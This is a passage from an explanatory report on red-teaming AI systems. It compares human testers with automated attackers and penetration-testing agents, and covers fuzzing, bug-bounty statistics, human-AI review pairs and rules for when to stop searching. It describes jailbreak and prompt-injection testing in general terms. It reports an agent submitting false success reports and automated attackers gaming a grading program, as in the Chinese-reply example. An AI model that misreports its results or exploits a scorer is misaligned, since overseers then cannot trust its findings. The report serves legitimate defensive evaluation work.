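| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with models from three companies | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
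| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 alone | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | not given |

ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues emphasise the low cost of an $18-an-hour version, which came seventh out of 15. Neither version's cost includes the wages of the people who watched each agent throughout and could shut it down.

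The agents also made more false reports. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports, while five of the eleven reports from the cheaper version of ARTEMIS were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password, but the website had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

Pooling results matters as much here as it did in the prompt injection contest. Together, the ten professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, while the better version of ARTEMIS found nine. Most of the 49 were found by only one or two people, so each extra professional was likely to find new ones. Ten more runs of ARTEMIS might also have found new ones, but Lin and colleagues ran each version only once.

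People and agents missed different things. Eight of the professionals took control of Windows machines through a remote-control page that works with a mouse and screen. ARTEMIS had trouble with the page and reported less serious faults in it instead. No professional broke into an old server that modern browsers refused to open because its encryption was outdated. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they worked from a command line and could skip the browser's check.

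Lin and colleagues then gave the cheaper version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint. They conclude that it was limited less by technical skill than by its ability to recognise what might be vulnerable. If the same is true of attacks on AI models, studies that give both people and automated search a list of goals will make automated search look stronger than it would on an open-ended task.

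The study included only ten professionals, so it cannot show how agents compare with the profession as a whole. Ten hours is also short for this kind of work, which usually takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

The models are also out of date. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never broke in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, which would pay a professional for 50 minutes at $60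 an hour.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The published accounts give no result for professionals on the same network, so the test shows how quickly agents have improved since 2025 but not how far ahead of people they are.

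### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To attack software, someone has to find a flaw and then exploit it, which means working out an input that uses the flaw to do something harmful. AI has improved at both steps, but the evidence is clearer for exploitation.

Much of that evidence concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser by the time Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

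*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

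The practical gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software with Mythos. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. As on Crucible, the number and quality of attempts rose together, so we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

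Results from individual projects are mixed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the newest models, including Mythos, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though Mythos found no new classes of flaw. On curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Results depend heavily on how well others have already searched the code, so a fair comparison between people and a model has to start both on code that neither has examined.

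Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. A model that can write a working exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. This saves time for the people who read the reports, a task that has become a major burden for bug bounties. Some attacks on AI systems can be confirmed in the same way. For example, if an attack is meant to make an agent send a forbidden email and the agent sends it, the attack has worked.

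### Which tasks to automate

Automated search should now do most of the red teaming when the organiser can state the goal exactly, a program can check whether the attack succeeded, and extra attempts use few resources. Testing an AI agent for prompt injection usually meets all three conditions. The attacking model should get the result of each attempt so it can revise the next one. Several separate runs are probably a better use of the budget than one very long run, because the searches in Nasr's study stopped improving early.

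People are still needed to decide what to attack. In all three AI studies, someone had written down the goals before the search began, and even GPT-Red's most realistic test started with a list of three goals. ARTEMIS had to choose its own targets, and it needed the most help with that. A model can suggest goals, but none of these studies measured whether its suggestions would include the failures that matter most to a particular product's users. Until a study does, an organiser should not assume that a program that breaks 84% of listed scenarios would have identified the ones missing from the list.

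Automation saves much less work when only a person can recognise the failure. A program can produce a thousand possible examples of prejudice against graduates of regional universities in an afternoon, but someone who knows the prejudice would need days to read them. An AI judge could sort them first, but it might discard the subtle cases that the exercise was meant to find. A few attempts by people who can judge the answers themselves may take less work per finding.

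Evidence is most limited for jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation. An organiser who wants to automate this work should first test both people and the automated search on the organiser's own target, with the same feedback and budget. The organiser should report results for the typical person, the best person and the whole group, and for a single run of the search and all its runs combined. Otherwise, either side can appear to win simply because its results pool more people or runs.

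A release decision calls for more caution than any of these tasks, because one kind of attacker may break a target that another could not. In Nasr's study, the automated search failed on nine of the 29 scenarios, and people broke all nine. A developer who had run only the search might have called those nine secure. The best automated attackers have improved a great deal since then, but when one of them finds no successful attack, that is still evidence only about the attacks it tried.

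## Combining people and automated search

An organiser who has both red teamers and an automated search can run them separately and pool the results, or have each build on what the other produces. The two are complementary if together they find more than either would alone for the same total cost, which is possible only if they miss different things.

### The arithmetic of overlap

To know what a second searcher adds, an organiser has to compare the lists of findings, because the totals don't show how many findings overlap. Suppose people make 40 findings, an automated search makes 60, and 30 are the same. Together they have 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 distinct findings, 10 of which only people found. With the same two totals, there could be as few as 60 distinct findings, if the search had found everything that people found, or as many as 100, if nothing overlapped.

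A pool of 70 findings doesn't prove that people and automated search are complementary, because using both also cost more. If each cost $10,000, people's findings cost $250 each on average, but the ten that the search missed cost $1,000 each. The organiser could have spent the second $10,000 on a longer search instead. Hiring people was the better choice if the longer search would have added five findings, but not if it would have added twenty. Few studies include the longer search. In Lin and colleagues' comparison with security professionals, for example, each version of the AI agent ran only once.

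The sum also assumes that people and automated search work separately. If one can use the other's results, together they may find things that neither would have found alone.

### Helping a search that is stuck

Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues measured this effect in software in *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017). They started with an automated bug finder that had competed in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It relied mainly on a fuzzer, which made small changes to existing inputs. A fuzzer can stall when the next step needs an input that makes sense. When that happened, the system sent a small task to an online worker, who saw a description of the program and examples of earlier sessions. The worker typed new inputs and earned a score for reaching parts of the program that nothing had reached before. The fuzzer then used those inputs as new starting points.

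Just over 300 crowdworkers and five computer science students took part. The crowdworkers needed no knowledge of computing. The targets were 85 small programs written for the contest, each with at least one vulnerability. Some versions of the system also used symbolic execution, which calculates what input would send a program down a new path.

| Who or what searched | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Share of code reached in a typical program |
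| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | 0 | 47% |
| Crowdworkers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| All three | 56 | 53% |

Working separately, people crashed one program and the fuzzer crashed 28. Together they crashed 48, more than their separate totals combined. People had reached more of the code than the fuzzer, but they used the programs sensibly, which rarely causes crashes. The fuzzer could alter a sensible input in strange ways.

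One program took pizza orders and required the crust first, then cheese, then toppings. People reached 52% of its code, while the automated methods reached 19%. People did not help with six programs that required technical knowledge and had little everyday meaning. The fuzzer reached 17% of the code in those programs with or without people, and 42% when combined with symbolic execution.

The researchers chose the 85 programs from a set of 250 because people could read their inputs, which favoured the human helpers. They spent about $2,000 on crowdworkers across all their experiments, or roughly $100 for each of the 20 extra programs that the full system crashed, excluding anyone else's time. More computing might have crashed some of the same programs. The result also predates current language models. A model trained on text about everyday subjects such as pizza could probably write such inputs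 itself, so few organisers would now need a crowd for this job.

A person may still help an AI agent that has overlooked something. Hints helped Lin and colleagues' agent, but the people who wrote the hints already knew where the flaws were, and nobody on a real red team would know that.

A simpler method is to give people only the scenarios that the search failed to break. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, they would have received only nine of the 29 scenarios. This saves most of the human effort when the goal is a release decision. It works less well for finding faults to fix, because nobody would look for a second weakness in the 20 scenarios that the search already broke.

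### Starting from a person's idea

People can also supply the initial ideas and leave a program to vary them. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tested this directly on two of their programs. One stored song lyrics and rejected certain words, and crowdworkers guessed the sort of words from a depressing message it displayed at startup. The other was a calculator, and people typed proper equations into it. The researchers ran the fuzzer for an hour from the human inputs and for another hour from software-generated inputs. It found the vulnerability in both programs from the human inputs, and in neither from the generated ones. The researchers chose these two programs because they expected that result, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often.

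For AI targets, a person might write an attack that nearly works and have a program try hundreds of variations. Mulla and colleagues recommend this approach, but their data from the hacking website Crucible seem at first to count against it. In these data, each case is one user attempting one challenge.

| How the user attacked the challenge | Pairs | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only by automation | 160 | 76.9% |
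| Some sessions by hand, some automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Only by hand | about 6,300 | 47.6% |

The 14-point gap between pure automation and the mixed approach is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that mixing does harm. People tend to automate after failing to solve a puzzle by hand, so many of the mixed cases probably began with a failure. Anyone who succeeded by hand in the first session had no reason to start automating.

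Mixed users succeeded more often than manual users, but that doesn't prove that mixing helps, because mixed users had by definition come back for at least a second session. A fair test would give an automated tool to a random half of the people who had failed, say, 20 times by hand.

The 2026 *PersonaTeaming* study tried this division of labour on AI models, with people supplying the personas. It tested the fully automated version in a separate experiment on six models, so the study can't show whether people and the program together did better than the program alone.

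In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia leave people with even less to do. A person states a goal in plain language, and a large model writes specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request, and rules for scoring the answers. The researchers used this material to train a small model as an attacker. The small model became more effective even at goals they had left out of its training. However, they took all the goals from an existing open-source toolkit for testing language models, so people had already decided what was worth attacking.

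### Checking what a search finds

Many organisers will let software search and have people confirm the results. Whether this is worthwhile can depend on the cost of confirming them. Lin and colleagues' agent, ARTEMIS, checked its own reports, but 7 of the 22 reports from its two versions were still wrong. For ten hours of work, the table combines the hourly costs in their study with two invented prices for checking a report.

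| Tester | Valid reports | Cost per valid report if a check costs $30 | If a check costs $120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARTEMIS, $59 an hour | 9 of 11 | $102 | $212 |
| ARTEMIS, $18 an hour | 6 of 11 | $85 | $250 |
| Average professional, $60 an hour | 6.9 of 7.1 | $118 | $210 |

When checks are cheap, the $18 version provides valid reports at the lowest cost. It becomes the most expensive of the three when checks are expensive, because the organiser pays for five useless checks. The calculation weights all valid reports equally and excludes the cost of supervising the agents.

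People are also needed to notice when an automated search has exploited the scoring. In an example from OpenAI's work on automated attackers, the target had instructions never to output symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked it, in Chinese, to reply in Chinese. The grading program would mark any reply in Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attacking models commonly produce such prompts. A person who read a few of these "successes" would see the problem immediately.

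This protection works only if people really check. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues divided the testing of a shopping chatbot between people and several AI agents. The agents proposed tests, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports. People chose what to try, decided what counted as a failure and approved the final report. Each of the 71 participants worked both with and without the agents.

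The average attack success rate rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. But the agents' suggestions could narrow what people tried next. Participants also often accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with little change, so their approval was weaker evidence than an independent judgement. The study had no condition in which the agents worked alone, so they might have done better or worse than 14.2% without people.

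An organiser can measure how carefully people check by planting known false alarms among the reports and counting how many get through. Asking for a person's verdict before showing them the agent's would also help. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on such reports. The practitioners wanted to know which areas the testing had covered, whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair, and how well the auditing agents themselves worked.

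### Criticism from a model

An AI model can also act as a critic, pointing out possible faults for a person to accept or reject. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model they trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language reviewed the same kind of code, typically for about 50 minutes per piece. In the combined condition, they started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. Other contractors rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

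| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented or trivial problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT | More | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |

The contractors in the pairs mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments, and less often added their own. They improved its reviews mainly by removing mistakes. McAleese and colleagues could also reduce false complaints by making CriticGPT more cautious, but it then missed more real problems. For a given number of false complaints, the pairs caught more problems than CriticGPT alone did at any of the settings tried. The pairs also required a contractor's time, so the experiment shows that people and CriticGPT complement each other in quality but not in cost.

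In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no criticism lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may be because CriticGPT picked out the more doubtful answers, which is useful in itself.

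The pieces of code in this experiment were short, CriticGPT is far behind current models, and McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could certainly have beaten CriticGPT. But the way contractors used its criticism still matters for anyone who has an AI judge read red-teaming transcripts. People who mostly delete false alarms will not recover the failures that the judge missed, so someone should read a sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's comments.

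### When pairs do worse

Outside red teaming, combining people with AI has often been disappointing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

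g = (average score of the pair − average score of the alternative) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The last column below shows each g as the chance that a random result from a pair beats one from the alternative, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Pair compared with | g | Chance that the pair does better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 0.64 | 67% |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | 44% |
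| People alone, where they were better than AI | 0.46 | 63% |
| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 | 35% |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the stronger of the two working alone. Pairs did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI. In one experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the pair 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the pair 69%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

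The type of task mattered too. Pairs underperformed when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). They may have outperformed when they created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), though the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Deciding whether a transcript contains a failure is a choice among fixed options, while writing an attack is a creative task, so a red team might expect pairs to be more useful for writing attacks than for judging transcripts.

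More recent AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the same researchers' earlier review. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown that the person was holding the AI back. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, because such experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

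These averages apply to only some of the ways to combine people with automated search. Most of the experiments required a single answer from the pair, so a person could spoil a good answer from the AI. When people and a search submit separate lists of confirmed findings and the lists are combined, adding the weaker list can waste money but can't remove a finding. A person can do more harm by choosing which of the search's attacks to pursue, or by overruling a judge that is more accurate than they are. On a task where automated search is already stronger, such as prompt injection with a stated goal, an organiser should let the search finish without interference and spend people's time elsewhere.

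### How OpenAI divides the work

There is little direct evidence from 2026 that people still find kinds of attack that a specially trained attacker such as OpenAI's GPT-Red misses, and one OpenAI result suggests otherwise. GPT-5.6, which was trained against GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human-written attack in a set from the 2025 prompt injection competition. The grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that the attack had failed. If people had used methods completely unlike GPT-Red's, some of their attacks would probably have worked.

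But those people had written their attacks for older models. They had no chance to study GPT-5.6 and try again, as a real attacker would. A better test would give people and GPT-Red a new product and no list of goals, then compare the kinds of failure each found.

OpenAI has described how it divided the work between people and GPT-Red in July 2026, though other laboratories may divide it differently. GPT-Red produced attacks in bulk for training and for many of the tests. People decided what counted as harm and which parts of a web page, file or email an attacker could realistically change. They also read samples of the attacks to make sure the automatic checks enforced those limits. Staff could steer GPT-Red with a few examples or a general strategy. They found it easy to control, but they judged this by reading its output and did not measure whether steering led to more findings.

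OpenAI also used human-written attacks as a separate test. If one program supplies both the training attacks and the test attacks, a good score may mean only that the model has learned to resist that program's usual attacks. Attacks from people provide an independent check, as long as they stay out of the training data. The set from 2025 no longer works well as a test, because a model that already resists every attack in it can't score any higher. People therefore have to keep writing new attacks against the latest model. Long conversations and jailbreaks are good places to start, since GPT-Red has had less training on both.

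## Deciding when more searching is worth its cost

People and automated search both tend to find the most common failures first. The remaining failures are rarer and take longer to find, until finding the next one isn't worth the effort. An organiser can't know in advance when that will happen, but can get some warning from the pattern of findings so far.

### Why each finding costs more than the last

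Suppose a chatbot has four separate weaknesses. A random attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of exposing the first, 1 in 100 the second, 1 in 1,000 the third and 1 in 10,000 the fourth. The expected number of weaknesses found is the sum of the four chances given by the earlier formula for independent tries.

| Attempts | Expected findings |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 |

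Each additional finding takes about ten times as many attempts. The later attempts are as good as the earlier ones, but most of their successes exploit weaknesses the team already knows about.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) observed this pattern in software. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and recorded crashes, known vulnerabilities and how much of each program's code the fuzzers reached. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines. At that rate, 512 machines could produce in under a minute the crashes that one machine produced in almost six hours. But finding more bugs in the same time took far more machines. Each doubling added roughly the same number of discoveries, so each further bug might require doubling the machines again. In some programs the returns were even worse. On Wireshark,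 which inspects network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by taking long recordings from ordinary runs and dividing the times, so that 512 minutes on one machine stood for one minute on 512. Their results therefore apply equally to searching for longer. They also assumed that machines share every discovery instantly. In a smaller test, 32 fuzzers that did not share their discoveries gained little more from working in parallel than simpler fuzzers that learn nothing as they go. This is another reason for a red team to keep a shared log.

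The pattern depends on some bugs being much rarer than others, so it would not appear if all the bugs were equally easy to find or if only one were left. Progress can also speed up again. Partway through a three-month run on libxml2, a program for reading structured documents, the fuzzer suddenly began reaching new code faster. A slow week is therefore weak evidence that further searching will find little.

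### Working out the price of the next finding

Suppose a red team has worked for 100 hours at $60 an hour, and each doubling of its total hours adds 4 findings. Another 12 findings would take three doublings, bringing the total to 800 hours, eight times the original effort. The additional 700 hours would cost $42,000.

| Total hours | Extra hours | Extra findings | Cost of each extra finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
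| 100 to 200 | 100 | 4 | $1,500 |
| 200 to 400 | 200 | 4 | $3,000 |
| 400 to 800 | 400 | 4 | $6,000 |

The 12 findings cost an average of $3,500 each, but the last four cost $6,000 each. An organiser who looks only at the average will carry on for too long. At any point, the price of the next finding is roughly:

cost of next finding = hourly cost × hours so far × 0.69 ÷ findings per doubling

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For this team, the price is about $10.40 times the hours already worked. If a finding is worth $5,000 to the organiser, the team should stop after about 480 hours.

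Red teamers may not follow this curve. The curve fits a search in which every attempt has the same chance of success, but people learn from their attempts and get tired. An organiser can check by plotting distinct findings against hours, with each step along the hours axis doubling the time. If the points lie roughly on a straight line, the formula is a fair guide. Plotting successful attacks instead would be misleading, because many can come from one trick.

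Later findings may also be worth more. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that rewards in the bug bounties it studied rose as a bounty's list of bugs grew. The trend implies that the hundredth bug earned roughly four times as much as the first. An organiser should therefore track the value of recent findings as well as their number.

Continuing to search after new bugs become hard to find can still protect against attackers who use the same methods. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google, which was already fuzzing software on more than 25,000 machines, uses 100 times as many for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker would then need even more machines to find anything new, and they say that one with twice as many as Google would have about a 15% chance of finding another bug. That looks too low, because a hundredfold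 increase is 6.6 doublings, and five bugs over 6.6 doublings is 0.75 per doubling. But even an average of 0.75 is very few bugs for five million machines.

An attacker with a better method needs far fewer machines. Several security practitioners made this point when Böhme and Falk asked for comments on Twitter. Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed and that better ways of varying inputs can reduce the resources needed "by orders of magnitude". In the chatbot example, a tool that raises the chance of exposing the rarest weakness from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 helps as much as making ten times as many attempts.

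### Fresh people or more hours

Maillart and colleagues used records from 35 public bounties on HackerOne, up to February 2016, to study what each extra person contributes. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a bounty's launch, then declined roughly as time to the power −0.4. At that rate, a typical bounty would get about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year. Twitter's bounty was one exception, producing bugs at an almost constant rate.

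Few hunters found many bugs in the same bounty. A tenth find by one person was about 1.4% as common as a first, but by then the hunter's total reward was about 25 times the first payment. Maillart and colleagues multiply these two trends to get an expected payoff, which falls as n^−0.45, where n is the number of bugs the hunter has found. At the tenth find, it is about 35% of its value at the first (10^−0.45 ≈ 0.35). This overstates the tenth find's value because it includes the rewards for the previous nine. Counting only the tenth reward would give about 5%. Across all 35 bounties, the expected payoff rose slightly with each find, so hunters had good reason to move between programmes.

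The number of bugs found in a bounty rose with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a bounty with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person has skills and habits suited to finding a limited set of bugs. They advise organisers to put resources into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

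The figures don't establish that advice, though it is plausible. The 2.1 comes from comparing different bounties, not from doubling the number of people in one. A well-known company may attract more hunters and have more software for them to search, and companies with more web traffic did receive more reports. The records also come from rewards paid, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If every researcher in the data has at least one find, twice as many researchers will tend to have about twice as many finds simply because of how the data were selected.

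Hunters may also stop for reasons other than running out of ideas. For each new bounty launched in a given month, existing ones each received about 1.2 fewer reports. Someone who left after three finds may have been close to a fourth but seen easier money elsewhere. Google's veterans found more valuable bugs after the company raised its rewards. Maillart and colleagues had no data on time spent, so they could not compare an hour from a newcomer with another hour from someone already searching.

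In Lin and colleagues' test of ten security professionals, most of the 49 vulnerabilities appeared on only one or two people's lists, which offers some support for bringing in new people. But everyone had the same ten-hour limit, so another ten hours from the same people might have been just as productive.

To test whether newcomers would find more, an organiser can split the next 60 hours between the current team and newcomers of similar skill, then count each group's findings that are not already in the log. The newcomers' hours should include the time they spend learning how the product works. If the newcomers still find more, it makes sense to keep rotating people.

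### Estimating how much is left

The mix of successes so far also helps to predict the next one. If almost every success repeats something the team has seen several times, the next will probably be a repeat too. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this into a number:

chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all successes

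Suppose a team has 200 successes, and 12 kinds of failure have each appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next success will reveal a new kind of failure is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. To see why, suppose that one of the 200, picked at random, had come last. It would have been new only if no other success was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 200.

At 6%, the team can expect a new kind about once in every 17 successes. If each success takes half an hour at $60 an hour, a new kind costs about $500. But 12 is a small count, so even if chance is the only source of error, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The organiser also can't work out from this estimate how many kinds remain. There might be one fairly common kind that the team has been unlucky to miss, or 60 rare ones that each account for 0.1% of successes.

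The calculation treats successes as independent draws from an unchanging set, so the target, the search method and the rule for merging duplicates must stay the same. Red teamers rarely search like this because they adapt to what they find.

The two invented teams from the section on measurement illustrate the problem. Team A had 100 successes of 5 kinds. At most four of those kinds can have appeared only once, so its estimate is 4% or less. Team B had 10 successes of 8 kinds, of which six or seven must have appeared only once, so its estimate is 60% or 70%. Both teams attacked the same target, but their estimates differ because Team A reused its tricks while Team B dropped each one soon after it worked. A bounty that pays only for the first report of a flaw also pushes the estimate up, because it discourages repeats.

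Counting how many people made each finding, instead of how many attacks succeeded, removes some of this distortion. If one person repeats a trick a hundred times, it counts as one finding. The organiser divides the number of findings that only one person made by the number of people who searched, which estimates how many new findings the next person would add. If ten people searched and 20 of their findings were each made by only one person, an eleventh should add about two. This works only if the ten searched separately and the eleventh has similar skills, time and tools. The estimate does not predict what a very different person or a new automated attacker would find.

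### Telling an exhausted search from a hardened target

A red team's discovery rate can fall because the team is running out of ideas or because the target has become harder to break. If the target stays the same throughout an exercise, a slowdown must come from the search, but if the developer releases a new version partway through, either explanation is possible.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The table adds two later models to the 10-minute and seven-hour results mentioned earlier.

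| Target | Harmful requests | Expert time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 before its launch, 2026 | Hacking | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The GPT-5.6 result comes from Penligent, a security company, which summarised OpenAI's account of the tests.

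These times don't form a steady trend. AISI has not said that the first two systems came from the same developer, so the gap between them may partly reflect how much different companies invest in defence. The expert also broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the second, and, as in fuzzing, repeating an old discovery takes much less work than making a new one.

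Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls the time it takes to break a model a "pretty rough metric". Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests but about ten minutes on other harmful ones, so a target can be well defended on one subject and easy to break on another. When a team's progress slows on the best-defended subject, switching to a new one may be a better use of its time than continuing.

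Attackers also improve, and Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. A later model may therefore be harder to break than an earlier one even if both took the same time. Automation further complicates the comparison, because an expert hour can now include far more attempts than someone could type. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused a request.

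AISI's experts also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company let them use unreleased prototypes and read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so they could study the others separately. An equally skilled outsider without this access would probably need longer.

Developers can't assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' deliberate work on defences rather than to more capable models.

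Rerunning old attacks is an easy way to start separating the two explanations. If they still work, the weaknesses are still there, even if the team has stopped finding new ones. If they fail, the target may be harder to break in general, or it may have become resistant only to those attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes two tests that together address this. The company checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then attacked it with its newest automated red teamers.

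A clearer test uses skilled people who have seen neither the old version nor the new one. Each spends equal time on both, in random order. If they make 0.2 findings an hour on the old version and 0.05 on the new one, the target has probably become harder to break. If they make 0.2 on both while the original team has slowed to 0.05, the original team has probably run out of ideas. The original team can't provide this comparison because it has already found the easiest failures in the old version. Redwood's trial came closer to this test by timing attacks on two versions of its story filter. Each success took about twice as long after retraining.

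### A rule for the next block of work

An organiser who wants faults to fix can divide the work into blocks of, say, 50 hours. Before starting, the organiser decides how much a finding of each severity is worth. At the end of each block:

1. **Continue** if the block's new findings were worth more than the block cost, including the cost of judging.
2. **Change the people** if the findings were worth less, especially if each person's list contains findings that nobody else made. Most newcomers should read the log so that they don't repeat old work, but one or two should start without it in case the team has overlooked something obvious.
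3. **Change the tools** if newcomers mostly repeat known findings. The new tool could be an automated attacker, more access to the model or a list of untested subjects.
4. **Stop** if blocks with new people and with new tools both cost more than their findings were worth.

One empty block is not enough reason to move to the next step. A team that averages two findings per block will still have an empty one about 14% of the time, but two in a row only about 2% of the time.

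Stopping should also be temporary. The organiser should save the successful attacks and rerun them whenever the target changes. A new model, a major feature or a much better automated attacker is a reason to start searching again. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. We therefore can't infer from the six-hour figure how long the updated safeguards would last.

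AISI's *Blog* describes optstop, an open-source tool released in 2026 that ends parts of an evaluation once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This makes sense for measuring the success rate of a fixed set of attacks, but stable results are a poor reason to stop looking for new kinds of failure, because the discovery rate can settle at zero while everyone keeps trying the same ideas.

A release decision also needs a different stopping rule, because the decision depends partly on how much effort it takes to break the system. The organiser should estimate how much effort a serious attacker would make and commit at least that much in advance. A team that stops because new findings take too much effort may stop before a determined attacker would have succeeded.

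### When a search finds nothing

If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, the limit at 95% confidence. After 3,000 failed attempts, that limit is 0.1%, so 1,000 out of a million similar attempts on a product could still succeed.

The same calculation works for hours. After 50 hours without a success, a team can rule out an average of less than about 17 hours per success. If successes arrive at random every 33 hours on average, as in the Anthropic system mentioned earlier, a team would find nothing in 50 hours about 22% of the time. It would need about 100 hours for a 95% chance of at least one success.

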